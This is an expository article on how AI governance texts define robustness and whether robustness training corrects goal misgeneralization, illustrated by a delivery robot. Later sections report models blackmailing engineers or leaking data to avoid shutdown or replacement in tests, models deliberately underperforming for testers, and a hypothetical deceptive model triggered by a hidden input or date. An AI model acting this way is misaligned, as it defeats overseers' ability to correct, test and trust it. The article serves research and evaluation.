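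The Canadian code covers more under its heading "Validity and Robustness". Under the code, systems should operate as intended and be secure against cyberattacks, and organisations should understand how they behave in the tasks and situations those systems are likely to meet. To achieve this, developers should test the system across many tasks and contexts, attack it to find weaknesses, assess cybersecurity risks such as data poisoning, and compare its performance with recognised standards.

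The Government of Canada assigns all four measures to developers. Organisations that only run a system share the cybersecurity measure alone, and only if the system is open to the public. A firm that deploys a finished model in a new setting therefore has no duty under this heading to test it there, even though natural distribution shift is likely in new settings. The firm must monitor the system for harmful effects, but that duty comes under human oversight.

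The American plan groups robustness with two other research aims in a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of how a system arrives at its outputs. The section starts from the observation that people poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced systems (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan proposes a research programme on all three aims under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The plan's stated reason is that unpredictable systems are difficult to use for national security.

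Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance* describes the plan's robustness work more narrowly, as "adversarial robustness". If that is right, tolerance of changed conditions such as snow has no obvious place in the programme. A wrong goal would fit better under "control", which in AI safety research usually means preventing a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. The law firm Steptoe says in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that experts in AI safety will recognise these concepts, although the plan does not use the phrase "AI safety". Breaking Defense points out that the plan only recommends actions, so it does not oblige any company to make its product robust.

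Combining attacks and accidents also makes it harder to find the right standard. The AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue, has a "Robustness" category that includes a standard for testing image recognition against both interference and adversarial attacks. The category also includes a general vocabulary of trustworthiness and several reports on securing AI, including one on the data supply chain. A company looking for a way to test its robot in winter could easily find documents about security threats instead.

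NIST largely separates tolerance of changed conditions from resistance to attacks. Its framework uses "robustness" as a synonym for generalizability and places it under "Valid and Reliable", while adversarial examples and data poisoning come under "Secure and Resilient". This resembles the division in Article 15 of the AI Act. The boundary is not strict, because NIST adds that resilience is related to robustness and extends to adversarial use. NIST's taxonomy of attacks also equates robustness with worst-case performance. A supplier who promises robustness "in NIST's sense" could therefore mean either property.

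Under the framework, a robust system should also perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings, as well as keep its score steady. A robot that stops safely in deep snow meets this requirement better than one that keeps driving towards a pavement full of pedestrians, though neither delivers its parcel. NIST discusses departures from intended functionality under safety, where it recommends monitoring systems as they run and being able to shut them down or change them. Like the OECD, NIST provides a remedy for a robot that goes to the wrong place but does not treat the error as a lack of robustness.

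### Wording that seems to cover goals

ISO's general definition of robustness requires a system to keep up its performance "under any circumstances", which no system could do. The draft adds that this general goal covers several related properties, which it distinguishes by domain, the range of inputs the system is meant to handle. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within that range. For a program that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, these include background voices, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs beyond the range, such as Austrian German. Testing the program on Austrian speakers lets buyers know what to expect, but it doesn't mean the program is suitable for those speakers.

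This division differs from the usual one between attacks and natural change, because the draft counts both resistance to adversarial examples and tolerance of background noise as in-domain robustness. Snow would be in-domain for a robot sold for year-round use and out-of-domain for one sold only for summer use.

Even a change in the mix of familiar cases can affect a program's error rate. ISO gives the example of a program meant for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. If it gets 4% of men's words wrong and 8% of women's (invented figures), its overall error rate falls from 6% to 4.8%. The rate would rise to 7.2% if 80% of the speakers were women. The program treats each speaker exactly as before, so a lower overall error rate may not mean that the program has improved.

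The testing procedure is much narrower than "any circumstances" suggests. At the start of a project, the organisation must specify which changes the system should withstand, how strong they may be and why it chose them. Before the assessment, it must also set a threshold for the drop in performance. If performance falls by less than the threshold, the system counts as robust, but only for the property under test. Where changes can occur together, such as rain and darkness, the organisation must test meaningful combinations as well as each change separately.

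A wrong goal can show up in such a test, but it would be recorded as poor performance. For example, if the delivery company includes gates in the domain, its robot will deliver fewer parcels and may miss the threshold.

Tests of whole sequences of actions come closer to a system's goal. Like the Spanish supervisor's guide, the ISO draft includes tests of reachability, which check whether a system's actions can lead to particular states. ISO warns that statistical tests can miss some of the sequences that lead to those states, and that testers may struggle to estimate how likely this is. It therefore limits statistical testing to systems with a small enough range of outputs and asks for enough sequences to cover that range. A robot that can take thousands of routes through a town may be too complex for this method.

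The ITU report defines robustness as consistent performance under unexpected conditions or altered input data. On the next page, it says robustness testing aims to ensure that a system "behaves correctly" when something unexpected happens, "whether technical or targeted". "Behaves correctly" is the phrase most likely to mislead a casual reader, because a robot that drives past a recipient is not behaving correctly in the ordinary sense. But the passage cites a case study on recognising traffic signs, where correct behaviour means reading the sign correctly.

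Further on, the ITU report calls robustness a measure of how well a model "aligns with expected behaviour despite minor input variations". A minor input variation is something like noise or a speck of dirt on a sign, not a recipient who has walked down to the garden gate, so this definition is not about AI alignment, though the word "aligns" could suggest it. The report also says that because developers cannot fully understand how advanced models work, current risk assessment methods often give no strong assurance against harm.

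Canada's phrase "operate as intended" more plausibly includes the goal. It appears in the outcome that signatories commit to, and it isn't restricted to accuracy or small changes. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), which announced the code, summarised the same heading as testing that systems "operate effectively" and are appropriately secure against attacks. The delivery robot at the wrong door might satisfy that summary but not the code's wording. The code's four measures fit the summary better than the broader commitment, since none requires a developer to work out what goal a system has learned.

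For Bengio and colleagues, robust systems continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make them fail. Just before this, they give the working definition of alignment in much current safety research, which is ensuring that AI "behaves as intended". Their definition of robustness adds only the range of circumstances. By these definitions, a robust system remains aligned when conditions change, and a robot that ignores the recipient at the gate is not robust.

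The two definitions are so close for a practical reason. Scientists still know little about what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so in practice alignment research concentrates on behaviour. Like the generalization-focused approach, this fails to distinguish a robot lost in the snow from one at the wrong door.

In their research agenda, Bengio and colleagues use the word much more narrowly. The section "Adversarial Robustness" deals with safeguards against malicious users. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways round the safeguards of 19 AI products, and reports that developers have nevertheless made such attacks much harder work. A company that followed this section closely would learn a good deal about jailbreaks, but not whether its model keeps the intended goal when no attacker is involved.

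Ji and colleagues explicitly include the goal in robustness. Their survey of alignment research, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026, lists robustness as one of four aims of alignment, along with interpretability, controllability and ethicality. In their account, a robust system must keep the correct objective, as well as its capabilities, across varied situations and under adversarial pressure. They discuss goal misgeneralization as a problem of learning under distribution shift. The survey is not binding, but it is a respectable source for readers who expect "robustness" to include the goal.

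### Wrong goals under another name

The EU's code of practice separates all three properties more clearly than any other text in the table. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and the chairs of the drafting group assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign the code use several lists to identify sources of risk. One list covers propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, and has separate entries for unreliable performance, misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to having a goal changed. Another list includes vulnerability to attackers who remove a model's guardrails.

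In the code's provisions on safety measures, "robust" describes the safeguards rather than the model. The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model to drop its refusals. The code mentions misalignment again under loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Every signatory must assess this risk, along with the risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

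Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they intend a model to operate. This includes the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse and the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Article 15 does not require such a description from providers of high-risk systems. Signatories must also evaluate the model's propensities, so the AI Office can compare what the company wanted with what the model tends to do. A written description will not cover everything, as the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test showed.

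The code's rules for evaluations also require signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. Ordinary robustness tests ignore this risk, but a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

The closest link between goals and robustness is in the code's examples of safety measures, which include defences against a model's own ability to undermine other safeguards. Here the threat to these safeguards comes from the model rather than an outside attacker. A safeguard that withstands it limits the damage a misaligned model can do, but does not change the model's goal.

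Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company may show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, but the Act's duties are binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the technical name "goal misgeneralisation" in its chapter on loss of control, where it places research on the problem among efforts to address the causes of misalignment. The word "robust" in that chapter refers to safeguards, as in the EU code. Research on goal misgeneralisation and work on safeguards are related only in that both might help to manage the same risk. Researchers try to prevent the wrong goal from forming, and also try to build safeguards that would contain a system that has one.

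According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report classes both loss of control and unreliability as malfunctions. They are separate kinds, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists invented facts, faulty code and misleading medical advice as examples of unreliability. Separating the two makes sense for the most serious cases, but milder wrong goals fit neither heading well. The promotion system that favours long office hours does not invent anything, and "loss of control" suggests something far more dramatic than a system its customer can switch off at any time.

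China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, also makes preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The first edition, from 2024, had a separate entry for weak robustness, which it described as susceptibility to both complex, changing environments and malicious interference. Like the OECD, it used one term for attacks and natural change, and it covered concerns about AI escaping human control elsewhere.

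*The Singapore Consensus* of 2025 covers robustness under more headings. Its section on building robust systems covers harmful inputs, tampering, and distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first. Distillation is an odd inclusion because copying a model doesn't change how the original works. The section on robustness testing is broader and includes new situations without an attacker. For example, a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently.

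Wrong goals fall mainly under specification and validation, the work of defining the desired behaviour and checking that the definition meets people's needs. In two examples, the developers rewarded the wrong thing. One is a chatbot that learns to pander to users' opinions because its training rewards answers that users approve of. The other is a model that found flaws in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems.

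The delivery company's robot better illustrates a point in the robustness section of *The Singapore Consensus*, which says that safety training depends on a valid specification, a learning signal such as rewards, and a broad enough set of data. The robot's training lacked only the broad data. The company rewarded the right thing, so the robot does not belong with these examples.

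## Whether defences against attacks and data gaps also correct a wrong goal

After its bad week, the delivery company could collect more data, train the robot in the hardest conditions it can find, or attack the robot's vision system and train the robot on the results. Engineers developed these methods mainly to keep systems competent. The methods can also change a system's goal, but only if they expose the system to situations in which the intended goal and the proxy require different actions.

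### More data, and data that separates the goal from the proxy

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it hands over and 0 otherwise. Let *e* be the share of training deliveries in which the recipient is somewhere other than the front door, and let *L* be the reward that a door-seeking robot loses on each of them. In all other deliveries it earns exactly what a recipient-seeking robot earns. Its average loss per delivery is therefore

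*e* × *L*

With *L* = 1, the figures look like this.

| Training deliveries | *e* | Deliveries that separate the goals | Total reward lost by seeking doors | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |

When *e* is zero, the door-seeking robot and the recipient-seeking robot collect the same rewards, however many deliveries they make. Adding ten cities, night driving and fog would make the robot more capable but would not train it to look for recipients. When *e* is 0.02, training penalises door-seeking, but only slightly. A robot that succeeds in 98% of deliveries looks nearly finished, so its developers may well stop there. More data of the same kind would help them measure the loss of 0.02 more precisely without increasing it.

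*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general version of the zero case. If two substantially different goals both fit the training situations, training may produce a system that remains capable in other situations but pursues the wrong goal there.

Representative data help in a more limited way. If 2% of real customers wait at the gate and the training data match, a robot that heads for the door will fail about 2% of customers, and the company will know this in advance. The estimate holds only while customers keep their habits. If 60% of them sit in the garden during a hot summer, the same robot will fail 60% of the time.

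When training data fit more than one goal, something other than the reward must determine which goal a system learns. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model in which a system chooses at random among several fixed behaviours and reinforcement learning adjusts the odds. Behaviours that earn less than the maximum reward eventually die out. Among those that tie for the maximum, the one that started out most likely increases its lead, because the system uses it more often and so reinforces it more often. A robot that starts with a slight preference for doors would therefore develop a stronger one with training.

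Their equations also show why a small *e* is a weak remedy. If only the goal and the proxy remain in the mixture, the odds shift towards the goal at a rate proportional to *e* × *L*. When 2% of deliveries separate the two (*e* = 0.02), the shift is fifty times slower than when all of them do, and a real training run may end before the goal becomes dominant.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs' initial leanings. They trained 108 programs to find coloured shapes in small mazes. A program that has only fetched red crosses has never had to choose between red things and crosses. Brown and Young then gave every program such choices, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 runs per pair. The programs chose consistently enough that one score per object predicted which object they chose more often in 89.73% of the pairs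 set aside for checking.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest influence. In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, colour had mattered more than shape, so developers can't rely on a fixed rule about which feature a system will learn to follow.

Later training did not erase earlier preferences either. Programs that learned to fetch one object and then another still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. However, the second stage did not penalise the old preference, because the old object was absent from those mazes. A company that retrains its robot on deliveries to the gate would do better to choose houses where the front door is also in view.

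### Ambiguous data in language models

Language models can also generalise differently from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on different sets of invented documents about an assistant's tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set explained the tastes by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant stated these tastes, which fitted both explanations equally well. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

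In this experiment, only the documents separated the two values, not the conversations, so explaining the intended goal may substitute for examples that isolate it. Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced, and it can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on documents about the intended principles and then on ordinary conversations reduced the rate of such behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With much more training data, the method without documents matched the other on the second model.

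OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. Training a model on documents with misaligned content made it behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. Whether the documents were aligned or misaligned made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI used different documents from Li and colleagues, and expects that other kinds may work better. It is therefore still unclear whether explanations can reliably replace separating examples.

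Even when training teaches a model the right behaviour, the model may apply it only to situations it classes as similar. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero because the model had come to imitate only Alice. In a second experiment, the labels were years. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 improved the answers for each year in turn, but the model still refused every question labelled 2027.

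The researchers had built these models so that no character answered every kind of question, which left training with no generally helpful behaviour to select. The results show that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere despite having the necessary ability, but they do not show how often this happens in models that were not deliberately built to fail.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is hard to predict which goals a language model will learn from its training. The researchers trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values drawn from Anthropic's published principles for its models. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one promoted the other. Measurements of the model's internal activity had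 a correlation of 0.45, while a perfect method of that type could have reached about 0.89. A developer who adds training data on empathy therefore cannot tell from the description of that value which other values will change.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached its goal. A goal-like object with no use still influenced the agent's behaviour. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instructions in its prompt did not fully override this association.

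### Training for the worst environment

If the situations that separate the goal from the proxy are rare, developers can search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares two training objectives for systems that practise on many generated levels, like those in a video game.

The usual objective is the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If *V*(*π*, *θ*) is the reward that a behaviour *π* can expect on a level *θ*, training looks for the *π* that maximises

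E [ *V*(*π*, *θ*) ], with *θ* drawn from the training mix

The alternative objective uses regret, the difference between the best reward anyone could expect on a level and the reward the system can expect:

*G*(*π*, *θ*) = max { *V*(*π*′, *θ*) : any behaviour *π*′ } − *V*(*π*, *θ*)

Part of the training program acts as an adversary and picks the levels where the system's regret is highest. The system then learns to reduce its regret on those levels, which changes which levels the adversary picks next. The aim, called minimax regret, is to make the system's worst-case regret as small as possible.

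An adversary that only looked for low rewards might choose houses with locked gates and nobody home, where no robot can deliver anything and the robot would learn nothing about recipients. Regret on such a level is zero, because the best possible robot does no better. Regret is high on a level with a recipient at the gate, because another robot would have delivered the parcel.

Real training never finds exactly the best behaviour, so the paper's two theorems assume that training may stop at any behaviour whose result is within a tolerance, *t*, of the best. The first theorem also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

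Under the usual objective, if *e* is no larger than *t*, training may stop at a behaviour that pursues the proxy perfectly. Such a behaviour loses at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss is at most *e*, which is within the tolerance. Under minimax regret, any behaviour that training may stop at comes within *t* of the best average reward in use, whatever mix of levels it meets there. This works because the ideal behaviour has zero regret on every level. A behaviour within *t* of that has regret of at most *t* on each level, and so at most *t* on average. (The guarantee is weaker if the system cannot observe everything about its level.)

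With a tolerance of 0.05 and *e* at 0.02, a door-seeking robot passes under the usual objective. It fails under minimax regret, however rare gates are, because its regret at a single gate is 1.

The researchers tested both objectives in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, which serves as the proxy. The third has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating ones. The share of separating levels in training was either zero or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. The researchers tested every trained program on 256 separating levels.

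With ordinary training on a fixed mix, the programs pursued the proxy until separating levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun would therefore not have been enough in the corner and key games.

The researchers also tried two regret-based methods. One stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible reward, which the researchers either took from the best score so far or calculated exactly. In the corner game, every combination of method and estimate produced programs that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were separating. The editing method with exact regret worked in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was separating.

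The replay method failed when separating levels were extremely rare or absent, because it seldom or never encountered one to store. The edits in the main experiments did not help, because they could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the method prevented the failure in the corner game even though the original mix contained no separating levels.

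Bad estimates of regret also caused failures. In the key game, a program rarely earns a high reward by chance when there are only three chests, so the best score so far does not reliably show the best possible score. The adversary therefore underestimated regret on the levels that mattered. With these estimates, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

Two assumptions limit how far the results extend beyond grids. Developers must be able to train the system in situations where the true goal and the wrong goal lead to different behaviour, and pursuing the true goal must earn more reward in those situations. If the delivery company's software records a success whenever the robot reaches the door, a door-seeking robot has no measurable regret at any house, and even a perfect adversary would find nothing wrong with it.

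### Adversarial training on altered inputs

Ordinary adversarial training makes small changes to the inputs and keeps the correct answer the same. A picture of a recipient at the front door still shows a recipient at the front door after every colour value has moved by two steps out of 255, so the share *e* does not change. The robot may learn to find doors despite stickers, but training on the altered pictures does not reward it for looking for people.

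Training an image classifier to resist attacks can even make it rely more on features that merely accompany the right answer. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports this effect in many cases. Before 2022, many researchers thought that attacks succeed because models rely on such features, which would suggest that a model trained to resist attacks relies on them less.

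An invented classifier that tells cows from camels illustrates the mechanism. It can use two clues, the animal's shape and the background. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier multiplies each clue by its weight, adds the results, and answers "cow" if the total is positive. One version uses shape alone, with a weight of 1. Another gives both clues a weight of 0.5. Both versions score +1 for a cow on grass.

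Suppose an attacker can change the clues by a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of up to 0.8. Against the first version, the best attack changes only shape and lowers the score by 0.8, to 0.2. Against the second, the attacker has to split the change between two clues, so the best attack lowers the score by only 0.8 × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.57, to 0.43. Adversarial training therefore favours the version that also uses grass. But for a cow on sand, with no attack, the first version still scores +1 and the second scores 0.

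Under an ℓ∞ limit, which caps each change separately, the attacker can alter both clues by the full 0.8. Both versions lose 0.8, so relying on grass brings no advantage. The advantage returns if the background signal is larger than the shape signal, because the same change then disturbs the background signal less. Moayeri and colleagues showed this pattern mathematically and numerically for simple linear models.

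They then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers. One test pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or at random. With random backgrounds, an ordinary model lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and a model of the same design with the strongest ℓ2 training lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more percentage points than their ordinary counterparts. In a second test, 95% of the training pictures showed land birds on land or water birds on water. The accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one was larger for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ℓ∞ models than for ordinary models.

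The hardened models relied more on backgrounds than ordinary models did, but tests using only corruptions such as blur and noise would not have shown this. On corrupted pictures, both kinds of model kept roughly the same proportion of their normal accuracy. The hardened models kept a smaller proportion than the ordinary ones on photographs of household objects in people's homes, where the usual link between object and setting does not hold.

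Wang and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 and found that the trade-off persists in many cases, with exceptions. Adversarial training with small ℓ∞ changes reduced reliance on the misleading feature when that feature accompanied the right answer only moderately often. It could also help when the misleading feature nearly always accompanied the right answer, if the genuine feature was easier to learn. The researchers tested this on artificial data with two features, partly because nobody has a good way to measure how easy a feature is to learn in real photographs. Developers therefore can't yet use the result to predict whether adversarial training will increase or reduce a particular model's reliance on a misleading feature.

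### Searching for unwanted behaviour

Adversarial training can also target behaviour directly. In this version, the adversary looks for any situation in which the system does something unacceptable, and training penalises the system for it. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops one such proposal, by the researcher Paul Christiano.

The standard requires acceptable behaviour rather than good performance. Honest mistakes are acceptable, as is failing to do anything interesting, so a robot stuck in the snow meets the standard. Christiano hopes that requiring a system never to behave unacceptably would not make its task much harder. The company would have to decide that driving past a waiting recipient is unacceptable.

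Hubinger gives a simple calculation of why good behaviour in training is not enough. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably in all *m* training steps, and will take *n* steps in use under exactly the same conditions. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in use is

*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

After 10,000 good deliveries, the chance of at least one bad delivery is about 1% over the next 100 and about 99% over the next million. These estimates no longer hold if conditions change.

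An adversary does better than random testing if it can find the cases in which a model misbehaves, but some of these cases are impossible to construct in advance. Hubinger cites Christiano's example of a deceptive model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a certain very large number. Nobody knows these factors, so no adversary can write the input, but the model can check them by multiplication if somebody publishes them. A model could also wait until a particular date to misbehave.

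The "relaxed" version lets the adversary describe a situation without constructing it, for example "the input contains the factors" or "the recipient is away from the door". An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to arise in use and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. To take invented numbers, if recipients are away from the door in 2% of deliveries and the robot would ignore 90% of those recipients, it would fail this way in 1.8% of deliveries, and the aim of training would be to reduce that figure. Since nobody can run the model on a description, the overseer would need tools to understand the model's inner workings, and the model must not be able to fool those tools. Hubinger presents these as conditions that the approach still has to meet.

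An early practical trial, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), used a language task in which the output had to avoid describing injuries. The researchers built a tool to help people find failures to train on. Other experiments have shown that adversarial training can fail to remove unwanted behaviour and instead teach the model to hide it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence about training on known failures. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to a data gap, because nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats, whereas the tests gave the models tools and let them act.

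Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests, with the assistant behaving well in every one. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it down to about 1%. Training on a very different set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data.

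The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on situations like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like the test. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Together with the audits, it suggests that developers who train on a known failure should also check for it in quite different-looking situations.

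### When a defence carries over

A defence against attacks or data gaps can be expected to correct a wrong goal if it exposes the system to cases where the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions, the feedback in those cases favours the intended goal, and those cases together outweigh the ones where the proxy succeeds. Even then, the correction may not extend to situations that the system treats as a different kind, as happened with the model that refused every question from 2027.

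For the delivery robot, training with altered street signs does not meet the first condition. Practice in winter meets it only by chance, for instance if recipients wait in their cars because of the cold. Practice at houses where people wait at the gate meets it by design, and corrects the goal if the robot is rewarded for reaching the person and does so often enough. The company would then still have to test the robot with recipients in the driveway and on the neighbour's porch.

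## Whether a robust system can be assumed to have the right goal

The delivery company could gather plenty of evidence that its robot is robust without ever sending it to a house where the recipient is at the gate. Suppose the company runs the usual tests first and the gate test last, and that it also has a second, equally skilful robot that did learn to look for recipients. All the figures are invented.

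| Test | First robot: parcels delivered | First robot: reached the front door | Second robot: parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 98% | At least 98% | 98% |
| Altered street signs | 95% | At least 95% | 95% |
| Snow | 94% | At least 94% | 94% |
| Recipient away from the door | 12% | 97% | 93% |

In the first three tests every recipient waits at the front door, so both robots go to the same place and get the same scores. In the last test the first robot still drives to the door almost every time. The 12% of recipients who get their parcel notice the robot and walk over to it.

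Nobody could work out the fourth score from the first three. Real use might not reveal the problem quickly either. If 2% of customers wait away from the door, the first robot delivers 96.3% of its parcels (0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 12%) and the second delivers 97.9%. A manager could easily blame the difference on bad addresses.

### An argument in which a word changes its meaning

Suppose a buyer learns only that the first robot has passed a robustness assessment. The buyer might reason like this:

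1. The rules require the robot to be robust, which means that it behaves as intended in unexpected conditions.
2. The company has shown that the robot resists altered street signs and scores well in snow.
3. That evidence establishes that the robot is robust.
4. So the robot will pursue its intended goal in unexpected conditions.

The conclusion is false, since the robot drives past people at the gate. Yet the company's evidence is genuine, and some governance texts do describe robustness much as the first step does, although Article 15 of the AI Act does not. The argument seems to work only because "robust" changes its meaning partway through, which philosophers call equivocation. In the first step the word covers the robot's behaviour in any unexpected condition, but in the third it can only mean that the delivery rate stayed high when two particular things changed, because the company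 tested nothing else.

If the word keeps one meaning throughout, the argument fails, though in a different place for each meaning.

| Meaning of "robust" | Do the rules require it? | Does the evidence establish it? | Would it guarantee the right goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended in unexpected conditions | Yes | No, because nobody tested most such conditions | Yes, as far as behaviour goes |
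| Keeps its delivery rate with altered signs and in snow | Only as part of something larger | Yes | No |

People often infer robustness from test scores. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) finds a general version of this inference in the AI Act, which assumes that every requirement has at least one metric that accurately measures whether a system meets it. The paper objects that nobody can observe a quality like robustness directly. Testers instead measure an observable proxy, such as accuracy on a particular dataset, and have to assume that it correlates with robustness.

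Developers can also improve a system's score on a specified metric at the expense of the requirement behind the metric or the system's main task. Roth and colleagues call this specification overfitting. They examined 74 papers that measured some additional quality, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve the metric, but 59 of the 74 papers contain no advice on how developers should use the results. According to Roth and colleagues, the Act also rests on the assumption that changing a system until it passes will not harm its overall performance. There is reason to doubt this, because adversarial training sometimes made image classifiers rely more on misleading backgrounds in experiments.

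The first three scores do not support even the weaker conclusion that the robot probably has the right goal, because they leave the odds between the two goals unchanged. But the door-seeking robot misses 88% of deliveries at a gate and the other robot misses 7%, so a single miss there shifts the odds from even to about 13 to 1 in favour of door-seeking.

The first three scores may still be indirect evidence about the company, since a company that drives its robot through a winter may also be careful enough to think of gates. A buyer can check by asking whether anyone stood at a gate.

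### Whether readers draw this inference

It is a mistake to infer that a system has the right goal because it is robust, whether or not anyone does so. It is plausible that buyers, auditors or officials make this inference when they read that a system is robust, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

There is also little research on related questions. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, notes that researchers had interviewed practitioners about explainability and fairness, but it identified only one interview study that came close to asking how they handle robustness. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) still reports a lack of empirical evidence on how practitioners check that a system meets the requirements of the AI Act.

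Some technical and legal writing contains wording that could lead readers to assume a robust system has the right goal. The glossary *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) describes a robust model as one whose performance varies little and then, in the same paragraph, as one that should "behave as expected" in likely, unlikely, anomalous or adversarial conditions. Nolte and colleagues explain the purpose of Article 15 with the 2019 Ethics Guidelines' phrase about systems that behave as intended, and then match the article's requirements to resistance to attacks and tolerance of natural change.

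The same shift occurs in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), a safety study of a driverless regional train. It uses an international standard's definition of robustness as maintaining a level of performance, "as intended by the developers", under any circumstances. It then divides the problem into attacks and natural variation. The phrase "as intended by the developers" refers to the level of performance, but a hurried reader could take it to cover everything the developers intended.

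None of these works concludes from the wording or the narrow tests that a robust system has the right goal, though a reader might. Schnitzer and colleagues even rule out that conclusion early on. They consider it impossible to guarantee that a model will behave as people intended in every situation, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of learned parameters that no developer chose.

Interviews suggest that even trained people mix up related ideas. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Most had studied machine learning, and nine of the 14 who returned a questionnaire had a doctorate. They often confused attacks on machine learning with other security problems. A participant might start a sentence talking about evasion attacks and finish it talking about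 cryptographic keys. But the interviewers did not ask about goals, and confusing two kinds of security threat is a different mistake from assuming a robot has the right goal because it can handle snow.

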